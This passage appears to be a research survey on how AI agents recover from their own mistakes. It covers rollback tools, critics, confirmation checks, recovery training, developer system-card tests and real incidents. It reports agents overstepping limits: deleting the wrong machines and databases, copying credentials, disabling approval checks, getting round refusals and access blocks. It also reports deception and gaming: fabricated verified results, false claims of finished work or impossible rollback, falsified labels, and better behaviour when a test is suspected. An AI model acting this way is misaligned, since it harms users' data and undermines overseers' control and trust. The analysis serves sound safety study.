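Starting over with notes achieved more than half of the gain from rollback with either model, and for GPT-5.4 mini the additional gain from rollback was not statistically significant. The stronger model gained more from rollback than the weaker one, 25.6 percentage points against 17.5. This may be because the agent has to choose when to roll back, which checkpoint to return to and what to write in the note, and a stronger agent should choose better. However, two models from one family are weak evidence for this.

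The size of the gain also depends on the test. MettleBench is hard partly because its tasks involve ordinary operations that the tools themselves can't reverse, such as rewriting a repository's history. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of about four tasks. Starting over with notes lowered it to 70.8%.

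Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time. When the software restored the messages but not the files, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the assignments, compared with 62.2% with no rollback. The restored messages no longer matched the files. Without the notes, it completed 51.2%, probably because it repeated itself. The researchers had set the model to choose its words with almost no randomness, so the same history would tend to lead to the same next step.

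In a further test, they took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure and continued each one twice from the same state, once with rollback and once without. Both agents knew that the earlier submissions had failed. The agent with rollback completed 30% of the tasks, and the agent without it completed 8%.

In all these experiments, a reliable checker reported the failure, so they test repair after an error has been flagged. Zhuang's team acknowledges that the system relies on outside validation to identify a stalled run. An agent that has enabled roaming on the wrong phone line gets no such message, so having the undo tool would not prompt it to reverse the change.

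Yu and colleagues come closer to that situation, because their reviewer has to judge from the run itself. They tested on a household simulation (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and questions that require tools (GAIA). The table gives the average success rate over the three and includes GA-Rollback, a 2025 forerunner that goes back step by step in environments that software can replay.

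| Model | No rollback | GA-Rollback | Rollback with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

Rollback with reflection gains 7.8 points for the weakest model and 4.6 for the strongest, but the strongest model also has fewer failures left to prevent. It reduces the number of failures by 13%, 18% and 16%, so the benefit doesn't clearly fade with capability over this range.

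GA-Rollback helped the weakest model slightly and made the other two worse, DeepSeek-V3 by 15 points. On ScienceWorld, it rolled back about three times per task, and the newer method at most 1.3 times. Yu and colleagues ran GA-Rollback as a competitor to their own system, though they followed official implementations where these existed. They prove that the best possible policy with a free choice of restore points is at least as good as the best one with a restricted choice, but they point out that this doesn't show how well a real model chooses.

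The method's two parts, reflection and rollback, each do little by themselves. With DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, success was 67.9% without any recovery method, 70.5% with reflection only, 69.4% with rollback only and 76.8% with both.

### What a stored state cannot restore

AgentRewind restores files in one directory. It does not undo the effects of network requests, calls to other companies' services or programs running elsewhere. It also has smaller gaps inside the directory. It does not restore files that hold passwords and other secrets, and if the directory is a Git repository, a rollback returns the files to their earlier versions but leaves the agent's commits in the history.

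These gaps can make a rollback misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose an agent emails a customer the wrong price, notices a problem and rolls back to a point before the email. Its restored record contains no email, but the customer has read one. The agent can correct the price or admit the mistake only if its note mentions the email, and the notes in both systems are mainly meant to help finish the task. An agent that can roll back and deals with outsiders would need a separate log of outgoing actions that rollbacks don't erase.

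On a shared system, a rollback can delete other people's work, as it did when Waghmare and Sufi restored a file that a second writer had since changed. The tests largely avoid this problem because the agents mostly work alone in closed environments.

### When outside correction makes runs worse

A second model that watches the agent could supply the missing signal that something is wrong. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a small critic model that estimates at each step whether a run will fail. The critic was accurate, rating a step from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. When the estimated risk passed a threshold, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

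Each cell in the table gives the agent's success rate without the critic and then with the best of four versions of the intervention.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

HotPotQA consists of questions whose answers combine several facts. There and on GAIA, the critic never helped, and it did severe damage to MiniMax-M2.1. The explanation is that an intervention can rescue a run that was going to fail, but it can also derail one that was going to succeed. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails without help, $r$ the share of those failures that help turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that help turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

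$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with $r$ at about 12% and $d$ at about 56%. The threshold is then 82%, so the critic should help, and on the full set of 202 tasks it did, by 2.8 points.

By definition, the formula fits the runs that $r$ and $d$ came from, so it is useful in practice only if a small trial predicts a larger one. The value of $d$ also includes ordinary variation between runs. An agent that succeeds on one household task in ten will often fail when it retries a task it solved, even without a critic, so much of that 56% may be unrelated to the intervention.

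The evidence of real harm is clearer on HotPotQA. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, on questions the agent would otherwise have answered at once. Undoing a single action often led the agent to drop a correct answer and start searching, which triggered the critic again. Intervening just as often but without regard to risk gave Qwen-3-8B a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic in the same comparison, so most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves. A much larger critic predicted failure no better, and larger agents were not consistently more robust to interruption.

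Zhuang and colleagues found a similar effect when a small monitor model reviewed every action and blocked those it classified as unsafe. On MettleBench, the success rate of GPT-5.4, which had more successful runs to disrupt, fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, while GPT-5.4 mini's went from 33.7% to 36.2%.

The same calculation explains why AgentRewind did so much better than the critic. Over three rounds, GPT-5.4 with rollback solved 69 runs that it failed without rollback, and failed six that it solved without it. That makes $r$ about 74% and $d$ about 4%. Rollback rarely disturbs a good run in AgentRewind because the errors the checker reports are real and the run ends as soon as a submission passes. Undo is evidently much safer when a reliable signal triggers it than when a prediction does.

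Vasudev and colleagues found that even with perfect prediction of which runs would fail, intervening only on those runs would have raised success on HotPotQA by just 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points. Running twice suits question answering because the discarded run has no lasting effects. An agent that changes customer records would have to make both attempts on separate copies of the records.

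### Checking the steps that change something

It may take less effort to catch a wrong action before it happens. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SABER* that only a few steps need this attention. They separated steps that change a record from steps that only look something up, using airline and shop tasks from τ-Bench, the predecessor of the customer-service test in *SecondChance*. Steps that change a record made up 14% to 18% of the total.

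They then compared the number of state-changing calls in each run with the number in a correct solution. Each extra or missing state-changing call cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the type of task. Each extra or missing lookup cut them by 1% to 19%. Part of this difference comes from τ-Bench's scoring, which is based largely on the final state of the database, and lookups don't change that state.

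SABER therefore asks the user for confirmation only before a state-changing call. A second model describes the call to the user in plain language. The agent also gets a short reminder of the relevant rules, and the software trims old parts of the conversation. In the roaming case, the customer would see which line the agent was about to change and could object.

Cuadron and colleagues first had to repair the test because some reference solutions broke the airline's rules and 31 of the 50 airline instructions were too vague. The results on the corrected tasks are below.

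| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Shop, without SABER | Shop, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |

The gain from SABER shrinks as the model improves. On the airline tasks it fell from 19.7 points for the weakest model to 8.2 and then 3.1 for the strongest, and on the shop tasks the two stronger models hardly changed. GPT-5 gained 17.3 points on the original airline tasks, but correcting the tasks raised its score without SABER from 45.3% to 78.9%. Much of the apparent benefit of asking the user probably came from clearing up vague instructions. All three models are several generations old, so current ones may gain even less.

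Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer in these tests. A real customer who gets confirmation requests at every sixth step may stop reading them, and no customer can catch an error that depends on the company's internal records. Still, nine errors in *SecondChance* became impossible to fix as soon as the agent made them, so even a modest gain from checking first is worthwhile for errors that can only be prevented.

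### Changes agents make to their own harness

Some agents edit their own prompts, tools and settings to work better, and these changes remain after the task ends. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can also supply a way to reverse such changes. They asked the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to improve a simulated harness in 600 tasks and to write a matching undo procedure each time.

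The model produced 478 changes that improved the harness. For a change to pass the undo test, its undo procedure had to restore the earlier state from at least 19 of 20 ordinary starting states and 19 of 20 unusual ones. 281 changes passed and 197 (41%) failed. An undo procedure can fail simply because it didn't record the old value. For example, if a change raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the harness afterwards contains only the 60. The procedure must also handle a harness that had no time limit before.

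The experimenters then gave the model up to four attempts to repair each of the 197 failed procedures, without altering the change itself. They varied which undo commands were available and how precisely the test described the failure.

| Undo commands | Report names the affected part and kind of fault | Report lists the exact differences |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 0 of 197 | 38 of 197 |
| Extended set | 180 of 197 | 167 of 197 |

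The original command set had no commands for files, network connections or the order of processing steps, so no model limited to it could have repaired most of the failures. A program with access to the correct earlier states could repair only 48 of the 197 failures with the original set, but 191 with the extended one.

On 300 new tasks with a harder test, the method succeeded on 35% to 50%, so the result of 180 out of 197 is probably optimistic. Restoring a plain copy of the affected parts also worked more often than EvoUndo. When other changes had touched different parts of the harness, restoring the copy worked in all 300 cases and EvoUndo worked in 243. When they had touched the same part, restoring the copy worked in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131. Sah and colleagues exclude outside systems from their model.

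Qwen3.8-27B also benefited from the extended commands and the exact reports, but less. The experimenters ran it with a different method of generating output, so the smaller gains don't show whether stronger models need less help.

### Training agents to recover

The remaining approach is to change the model. PALADIN trains agents on errors that experimenters injected. Hu and colleagues, who built the *CUA-Recovery* test for desktop agents, argue that the errors in existing training data are mostly simple slips such as invalid clicks, while real failures come mostly from wrong decisions. *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (2025), which introduced the AgentErrorBench collection, instead diagnoses the causes of failed runs by text-based agents. Zhuang and colleagues note that lessons from finished runs can improve later attempts but give an agent little help with an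 error it has just made.

Hu and colleagues built training data from agents' failures. They replayed a failed run to some point after the error and had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue with a hint about what had gone wrong. If it failed, they gave it a more specific hint. They kept a continuation only if the final check confirmed that the task was complete, and then deleted the hint. The model therefore learned from examples in which an agent notices and repairs an error that nobody has pointed out. The dataset, CUA-Recovery-Train, has 8,577 examples averaging 60 steps.

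To separate the effect of recovery training from that of extra practice, the researchers trained a second copy of the model on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. In the table, awareness is averaged over the six restart points, using the original model's own failures. Clean-start completion is for the shorter original tasks.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on successful runs | Trained on recoveries |
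|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of the error | 19.9% | 23.6% | 35.2% |
| Completed from a clean start | 9.2% | 13.8% | 24.5% |

Training on recovery examples helped much more than training on successful ones, even on tasks that began without an error. The gain carried over to live websites outside the training environment, where completion rose from 24.1% to 34.9%. Full completion after the model's own errors improved far less. It rose from 1.2% to 4.7% when the model resumed immediately after an error, and when the model resumed 20 or more steps later, it fully completed no tasks before or after training.

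The trained model also did better than Kimi-K3 on Kimi-K3's own failures when it took over within ten steps of the error. Immediately after the error, it completed 16.6% of the tasks and Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%, although Kimi-K3 is far stronger from a clean start. This comparison may favor the trained model, because Kimi-K3 had to overcome its own misunderstanding, while the trained model only had to overcome another model's. At 20 steps after the error, Kimi-K3 completed 23.1% and the trained model 15.2%.

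These results all come from one open model that completed fewer than one in ten tasks before training, so they can't show whether recovery examples would improve a much stronger model as much.

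## What developers' release tests show about undoing and admitting mistakes

Hu and colleagues improved a weak open model by training it on recoveries, but their work doesn't show what such training does for a much stronger model. OpenAI's system cards, the safety-testing reports that accompany its new models, provide some evidence. OpenAI has trained its coding models to undo their own changes, and the cards include some of their scores on tests of this ability. OpenAI designs and runs the tests itself, chooses which results to publish, and changes the tests from one card to the next.

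### From sparing the user's edits to undoing one's own

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a directory of code that the user may be editing at the same time. An ordinary instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead it to delete files permanently. OpenAI's November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a section on this risk. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) adds that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the run.

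OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The company also changed the instructions in the command-line version of Codex so that the agent would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. To check the result, OpenAI built a "destructive action avoidance" test, which measures whether the model preserves the user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

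A second test, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), comes closer to measuring recovery than avoidance tests do. The agent works for a long time in a workspace that also contains a simulated user's changes, then has to reverse its own changes and leave the user's intact. OpenAI's description suggests that "perfect reversion" is the share of cases in which the agent does both, though OpenAI does not publish the exact scoring rules. "User work preserved" is the share in which the user's changes survive.

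The changes the agent reverses need not be mistakes, and the clean-up seems to be its assigned task. The test is therefore more like the repair plans in *SecondChance* than the runs without help. It can show whether an agent can clean up after itself, but not whether it would notice that it should.

### Whose edits are whose

Suppose an agent changes twenty lines in a settings file, and the user meanwhile corrects a server address in the same file. The user then asks the agent to undo its work. Git can list every change since the last commit, but it doesn't record who made the uncommitted ones. Restoring the last committed version would delete the user's correction along with the agent's changes. The file the user wants, with the correction but without the agent's changes, has never existed, so the agent has to build it line by line.

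The agent's main evidence of who wrote what is its own record of the run, which can be incomplete. GPT-5.3-Codex relies on compaction, which condenses the earlier parts of a long run so that the model can keep working. A condensed record might mention that the agent updated the settings without listing the lines it changed. OpenAI also describes the simulated user's work as "implicit", which presumably means that the agent has to discover it without being told.

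Rollback doesn't solve this problem, because restoring the whole directory would remove the user's correction along with the agent's lines.

### Scores up to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports much higher reversion scores than the GPT-5.4 card did seven weeks earlier. The two cards give the same figures for the older models.

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
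|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The avoidance score is a poor guide to recovery, as the results for GPT-5.3-Codex show. OpenAI had trained the model to spare the user's conflicting edits, and it scored 12 points higher on avoidance than GPT-5.2-Codex. But when it had to undo its own work, it almost never succeeded, and the user's work survived in only 8% of cases. If the training had simply made it reluctant to revert anything, the user's work would usually have survived. More likely, the model learned to leave other people's edits alone while building something but did not do the same when cleaning up.

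OpenAI trained the later models to revert their own changes after long runs while protecting the simulated user's work, and the scores rose. If a perfect reversion requires that the user's work survives, the remaining cases are those where the agent damaged that work (47% of all cases for GPT-5.4 and 43% for GPT-5.5) and those where it spared the work but did not fully undo its own changes (35% and 5%).

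Nearly all of the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 therefore came from finishing the clean-up in cases where the user's work was already safe. GPT-5.5 was barely better at preserving users' work, and it still lost some in more than two out of five cases. Losing a user's work is worse than leaving the agent's edits in place, because the lost work may be unrecoverable. OpenAI chose long and difficult runs for this test, so such losses are probably much less common in ordinary use.

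The reversion score fits GPT-5.5's record in *SecondChance*, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The model can often reverse a change when asked, but it never reversed the phone errors on its own.

OpenAI gives neither the number of cases nor a margin of error for these scores. The jump from 0.18 to 0.52 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the avoidance scores of 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90 could be noise. OpenAI also trained the models on much the same situation it tested, so the gain may not extend to changes in a customer database or a bank account.

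### What replaced the reversion score

The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), replaces the reversion test with a combined score, listed next to avoidance, for cases in which the agent finishes a challenging task correctly and overwrites nothing it should have kept. The GPT-5.6 family consists of the flagship Sol, the mid-sized Terra and the small Luna.

| Model | Avoidance | Avoidance and correct result |
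|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The old score had a weakness, because an agent can avoid all damage by doing very little. The combined score fixes this but does not measure whether the agent can undo anything. OpenAI does not explain why it stopped reporting reversion or how it scores an agent that overwrites a file and then restores it.

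GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote protected material in 17% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 12%. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested and released its models with extra instructions to be careful. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them so that they could act more independently. Some of the decline from GPT-5.5 may be due to the missing instructions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 in the April card and 0.88 in the July card because OpenAI tests recent versions of its older models and the results vary a little.

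The safety and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, omit the avoidance and reversion scores. They report new tests of whether the model respects restrictions, asks for approval and describes its work truthfully. The appendix for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna repeats most of these tests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several later publications, including October updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. Unless one of them includes the reversion test, the last model with a published result on it is GPT-5.5, several models before the GPT-6.1-sol that did so well in *SecondChance*.

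The closest thing to a successor is a test in the Astra card's section on "dots", agents that run permanently and handle a user's recurring work. OpenAI gave a dot a first task, then a series of related ones, then a final one, all in the same environment. The dot's permissions often changed between tasks without announcement, so it had to work them out from business records and earlier decisions. The monitor flagged moderate violations in 8.6% of cases with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. Typical violations were carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document. None were severe. As with reversion, the agent has to remember which things belong to which job, and this gets harder as the work gets longer. The test does not require the agent to undo a violation afterwards.

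### Mistaking existing work for its own

The GPT-5.5 card also describes a test in a more natural setting. OpenAI cut off records of its own employees' coding sessions and let the new model write the next turn. Another program simulated the responses to the model's commands, because running them could have changed real systems. The simulation was fairly convincing, since a judge model shown pairs of real and simulated records picked the real one only 52.5% of the time, close to chance. A monitor then classified each new turn by type of misbehaviour and by severity, from 0 to 4.

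GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories, almost always at low severity. Behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to (level 3) occurred in 0.01% of turns for both models. When reviewers sorted the flagged turns into recurring patterns, they found that GPT-5.5 was significantly more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though existing work was its own. It was also more likely to ignore the user's limits on code changes and to act when the user had only asked a question.

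An agent that confuses authorship in this way might delete a colleague's half-finished function when it cleans up, or claim the function as its own work in its report. OpenAI doesn't say which happened. The finding is compatible with the higher reversion score, because GPT-5.5 had also barely improved at protecting the user's work in that test.

A major limitation of these simulations for studying recovery is that they cover only one turn, meaning everything the agent does before it hands back to the user. They therefore don't measure whether an agent would repair the damage or deny it after the user's next message. Two of the level 3 examples from GPT-6 Astra's simulation illustrate this. In one, the user wanted an emergency change deployed from an unreviewed branch, and Astra altered the deployment script to allow an exception to the rule against deploying such branches. In the other, it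 turned off per-action approval for a helper that runs every hour, then published and scheduled the helper. Both changes would outlast the task. Only later turns could have shown whether Astra would restore the rule after the emergency or tell the user that the exception was still there.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol did after going too far

GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the user's request more often than GPT-5.5, both in the simulation and when OpenAI's employees used it. OpenAI says the absolute rates remain low. It attributes the behavior to eagerness to finish the task and to assuming that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. It suspects that part of the increase comes from greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, and it has seen stronger effects when the instructions stress persistence. OpenAI advises users to supervise the agent's coding work, particularly on long runs.

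OpenAI published its monitor's summaries of three cases from internal use, and two of them include what the model did afterwards. In the first, a user had authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines, called 1, 2 and 3 in the summary. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped active processes there and forcibly removed working copies of code. Later it acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected. This is a mistaken action in the sense used here because Sol was trying to carry out a real request on the wrong target, much like the agent that enabled roaming on the wrong phone line. The admission was honest, but by then Sol could probably do nothing more than disclose the possible loss, because unsaved work can't be recreated from a deleted copy.

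In the second case, Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. Sol checked the claim only after somebody challenged it, and then quickly found that the script assigned the known target value, which the integral had never produced.

In the third case, Sol copied cached login credentials from one machine to another without the user's authorisation, to keep a data job running. The summary does not mention Sol admitting this or removing the copied files.

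Three summaries chosen by OpenAI can't show how often Sol admits its mistakes. They are also brief accounts by a monitoring model and don't include the conversations. In the first two, Sol acted and gave a full explanation only after something had gone wrong or somebody had complained. Similar behavior also affected customers, and The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files.

### Stopping to ask

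An agent that asks before acting can prevent errors it could not repair. OpenAI's system cards from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 include a test of whether a model operating a computer asks for confirmation when its instructions require it. Every model scored at least 0.98 on financial transactions and on high-stakes messages, and between 0.91 and 0.94 on other confirmations. The scores hardly changed between model generations and are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

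A harder test in the Astra card produced different results. OpenAI placed agents in simulated workplace applications for email, messaging, project management and sales, and deliberately made mistakes easy through ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and similar items. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran each agent once without a confirmation policy and once with users' default policy, which lists when the agent must stop and get approval. The table shows how often the agents caused each unwanted outcome.

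| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

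GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions in the older test, but here it made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases even with the policy. The new tasks are designed to cause errors, so the two results are compatible, and they show how much a score depends on the difficulty of the test. The policy cut Sol's unwanted outcomes by more than half but changed little for Astra, which had far fewer to prevent. Cuadron and colleagues found the same pattern with SABER, where asking before each change helped weaker models most.

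Capability did not predict safety within the GPT-5.6 family, since the cheaper Terra caused fewer unwanted outcomes than Sol both without the policy (13.5%) and with it (5.7%). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. That is true of the overall rate, but for data destruction Astra did better only without the policy, because all four models scored 0.0% with it. The test counts outcomes, so an agent that reversed a wrong step in time might pass, but OpenAI does not report how often that happened.

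OpenAI also treats asking too much as a fault and tests for it. Its deception tests for GPT-5.4 included a category for unnecessary requests for confirmation, and the GPT-5.6 card describes an evaluation of models that ask permission as a way to avoid a task they could do. An agent that has just changed the wrong phone line therefore has to weigh asking before it repairs the mistake against asking needlessly. In *SecondChance*, GPT-6.1-sol usually made the repair first and reported it afterwards. Training against needless questions may be part of the reason, but OpenAI has published nothing that confirms this.

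Two new tests for Astra start just after something stops the agent, much as *SecondChance* starts just after an error. In the first, a command has been refused by Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands. The agent may give up or look for a safer way, but it fails if it retries something similar or gets round the check. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying, and Astra never failed. In the second test, the environment blocks the agent, for instance with an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way round the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The developers built both tests after Astra's training had ended, so it can't have trained on them. The situations in the tests are mostly low-stakes.

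These tests score persistence in the opposite way from the fault-injection studies. Finding another route counts as recovery from a permanent fault in *When Tools Fail*, but here an agent fails if it finds a way around a refusal. Both rules make sense because a refusal, unlike a broken tool, is a decision by someone with authority. But an agent that has learned from fault-injection exercises to keep trying may treat both as errors to overcome. It has to work out from a short message why the call failed, and the agents in Kraishan's experiment reacted to three kinds of error message at almost identical rates.

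Asking for permission also helps little unless the agent waits for an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra often attacked simulated targets outside the exercise. It tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of these cases, its reasoning shows that it knew the replies were automated.

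### Claims of work that was not done

Others can repair the damage from an agent's failures only if the agent reports them. In *SecondChance*, most models almost never told the customer about an error unless they had a repair plan; OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the exception. OpenAI's own tests suggest that honesty about failures improved sharply between its July and September models.

In the simplest of these tests, the model gets a question that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The error is obvious and the model can't fix it, so it can only tell the user. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 1.6%.

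Another test, on coding, counts misleading statements in the final message, such as false claims that the model completed an action, ran a check or is still working in the background. At maximum effort, Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. In a slightly revised version, it made them nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model than Astra. OpenAI chose tasks that would provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in its own products, so ordinary users should see much lower rates.

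A small change to a test can evidently change the ratio between two models' failure rates a lot when one of the rates is close to zero. In the main text of the Astra card, Sol's failure rate in the search test is ten times Astra's. The figures of 77.8% and 1.6% come from an appendix that OpenAI added after revising the test, and there Sol's rate is almost fifty times Astra's. Astra failed less often than Sol in both versions.

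In some settings, the improvement began before Astra. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol on past ChatGPT conversations, the model misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did. But in OpenAI's internal coding traffic, it took serious unwanted actions more often and sometimes fabricated research results. A chat user and an employee running a long coding job at maximum effort may therefore have quite different experiences of the model's honesty.

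OpenAI's researchers also read cases in which a monitor that sees only the model's private reasoning had missed a misleading report. GPT-5.6 Sol typically recognised that its tools were not working, treated the problem as temporary or thought about ways round it, and often planned to be open about it. In its final message, it then presented unverified work as finished. GPT-5.5 more often stated outright in its reasoning that it would answer as though the changes had been made. These are selected cases, but they suggest that an agent can notice an error, intend to report it, and still not tell the user. A test that looks for awareness only in the agent's reasoning, as *CUA-Recovery* does, would correctly credit such an agent with noticing the error, but would not show whether the user was told.

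### How the models behave when they suspect a test

OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks to estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary internal use. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Milder flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, with decreases in categories including deception and concealed uncertainty, but flags for searching for credentials became more frequent.

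Astra's reasoning, however, showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would look safer than it is. OpenAI therefore also compared only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed such signs, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags at level 3. This is somewhat reassuring, but Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessors could, so it could suspect a test without writing that down.

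Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In an exercise that involved labeling data for research on the welfare of AI systems, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The falsifications were deliberate rather than mistaken, but Astra's answers to follow-up questions are relevant to disclosure. In some cases it repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehavior are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

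## What happened after real agents did damage

Apollo's concern that a model may behave better when it suspects a test applies much less to ordinary use, where agents work on real files and customer records. Published accounts of incidents also cover what happened after the run ended, so they can show whether the owner got the data back and who recovered it. But most of this evidence is users' posts, companies' statements and news stories based on them.

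### A rollback that the agent called impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune reported, based on Lemkin's posts, that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on all changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when some queries came back empty.

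The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and got his data back. A Replit spokesperson says in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim and that stored checkpoints had reversed the deletion.

This agent disclosed its error but made a false claim, so by the standard of *SecondChance* the run would have failed even if the agent had restored the database itself. The false claim probably mattered more than the apology, because a user who believed it might have spent weeks rebuilding the data by hand. Replit made the agent search the company's documentation so that it gives more accurate answers, and separated test databases from live ones. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge a claim like the agent's.

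### Files in an "unknown location"

The agent in the Gemini CLI case also gave wrong information about recovery. Its user, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a cybersecurity firm, discovered the problem only when he couldn't find the new folder on his desktop. According to an account on Slashdot, after several failed searches the agent admitted that the files were gone.

Gupta shared his story on the forum Hacker News as anuraag2601, in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, and a commenter there quoted the agent's admission. The agent wrote that its command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that its later moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". Its diagnosis of the failed command was good but came too late, and it was wrong about what had happened to the files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the moves had overwritten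 all but one of them. When a move command names a folder that doesn't exist, the computer can treat that name as a new name for the file, so each file replaced the one before it.

Gupta asked the agent to reverse the operation, but its attempts failed. The files had overwritten each other, so moving them again could not bring them back. Vanlightly doubts that such an agent should attempt a repair at all, since it would be relying on the same false beliefs about the disk that caused the damage.

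### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* relies on founder Jer Crane's account of what an agent did there on April 24, 2026. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and found a suitable access key in an unrelated file. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and a single call took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it.

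Crane then asked the agent to explain, and it answered that it had guessed instead of checking, had acted without being asked and had not understood the command. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent had assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not read Railway's documentation. The deletion was a mistaken action because the agent could have checked first.

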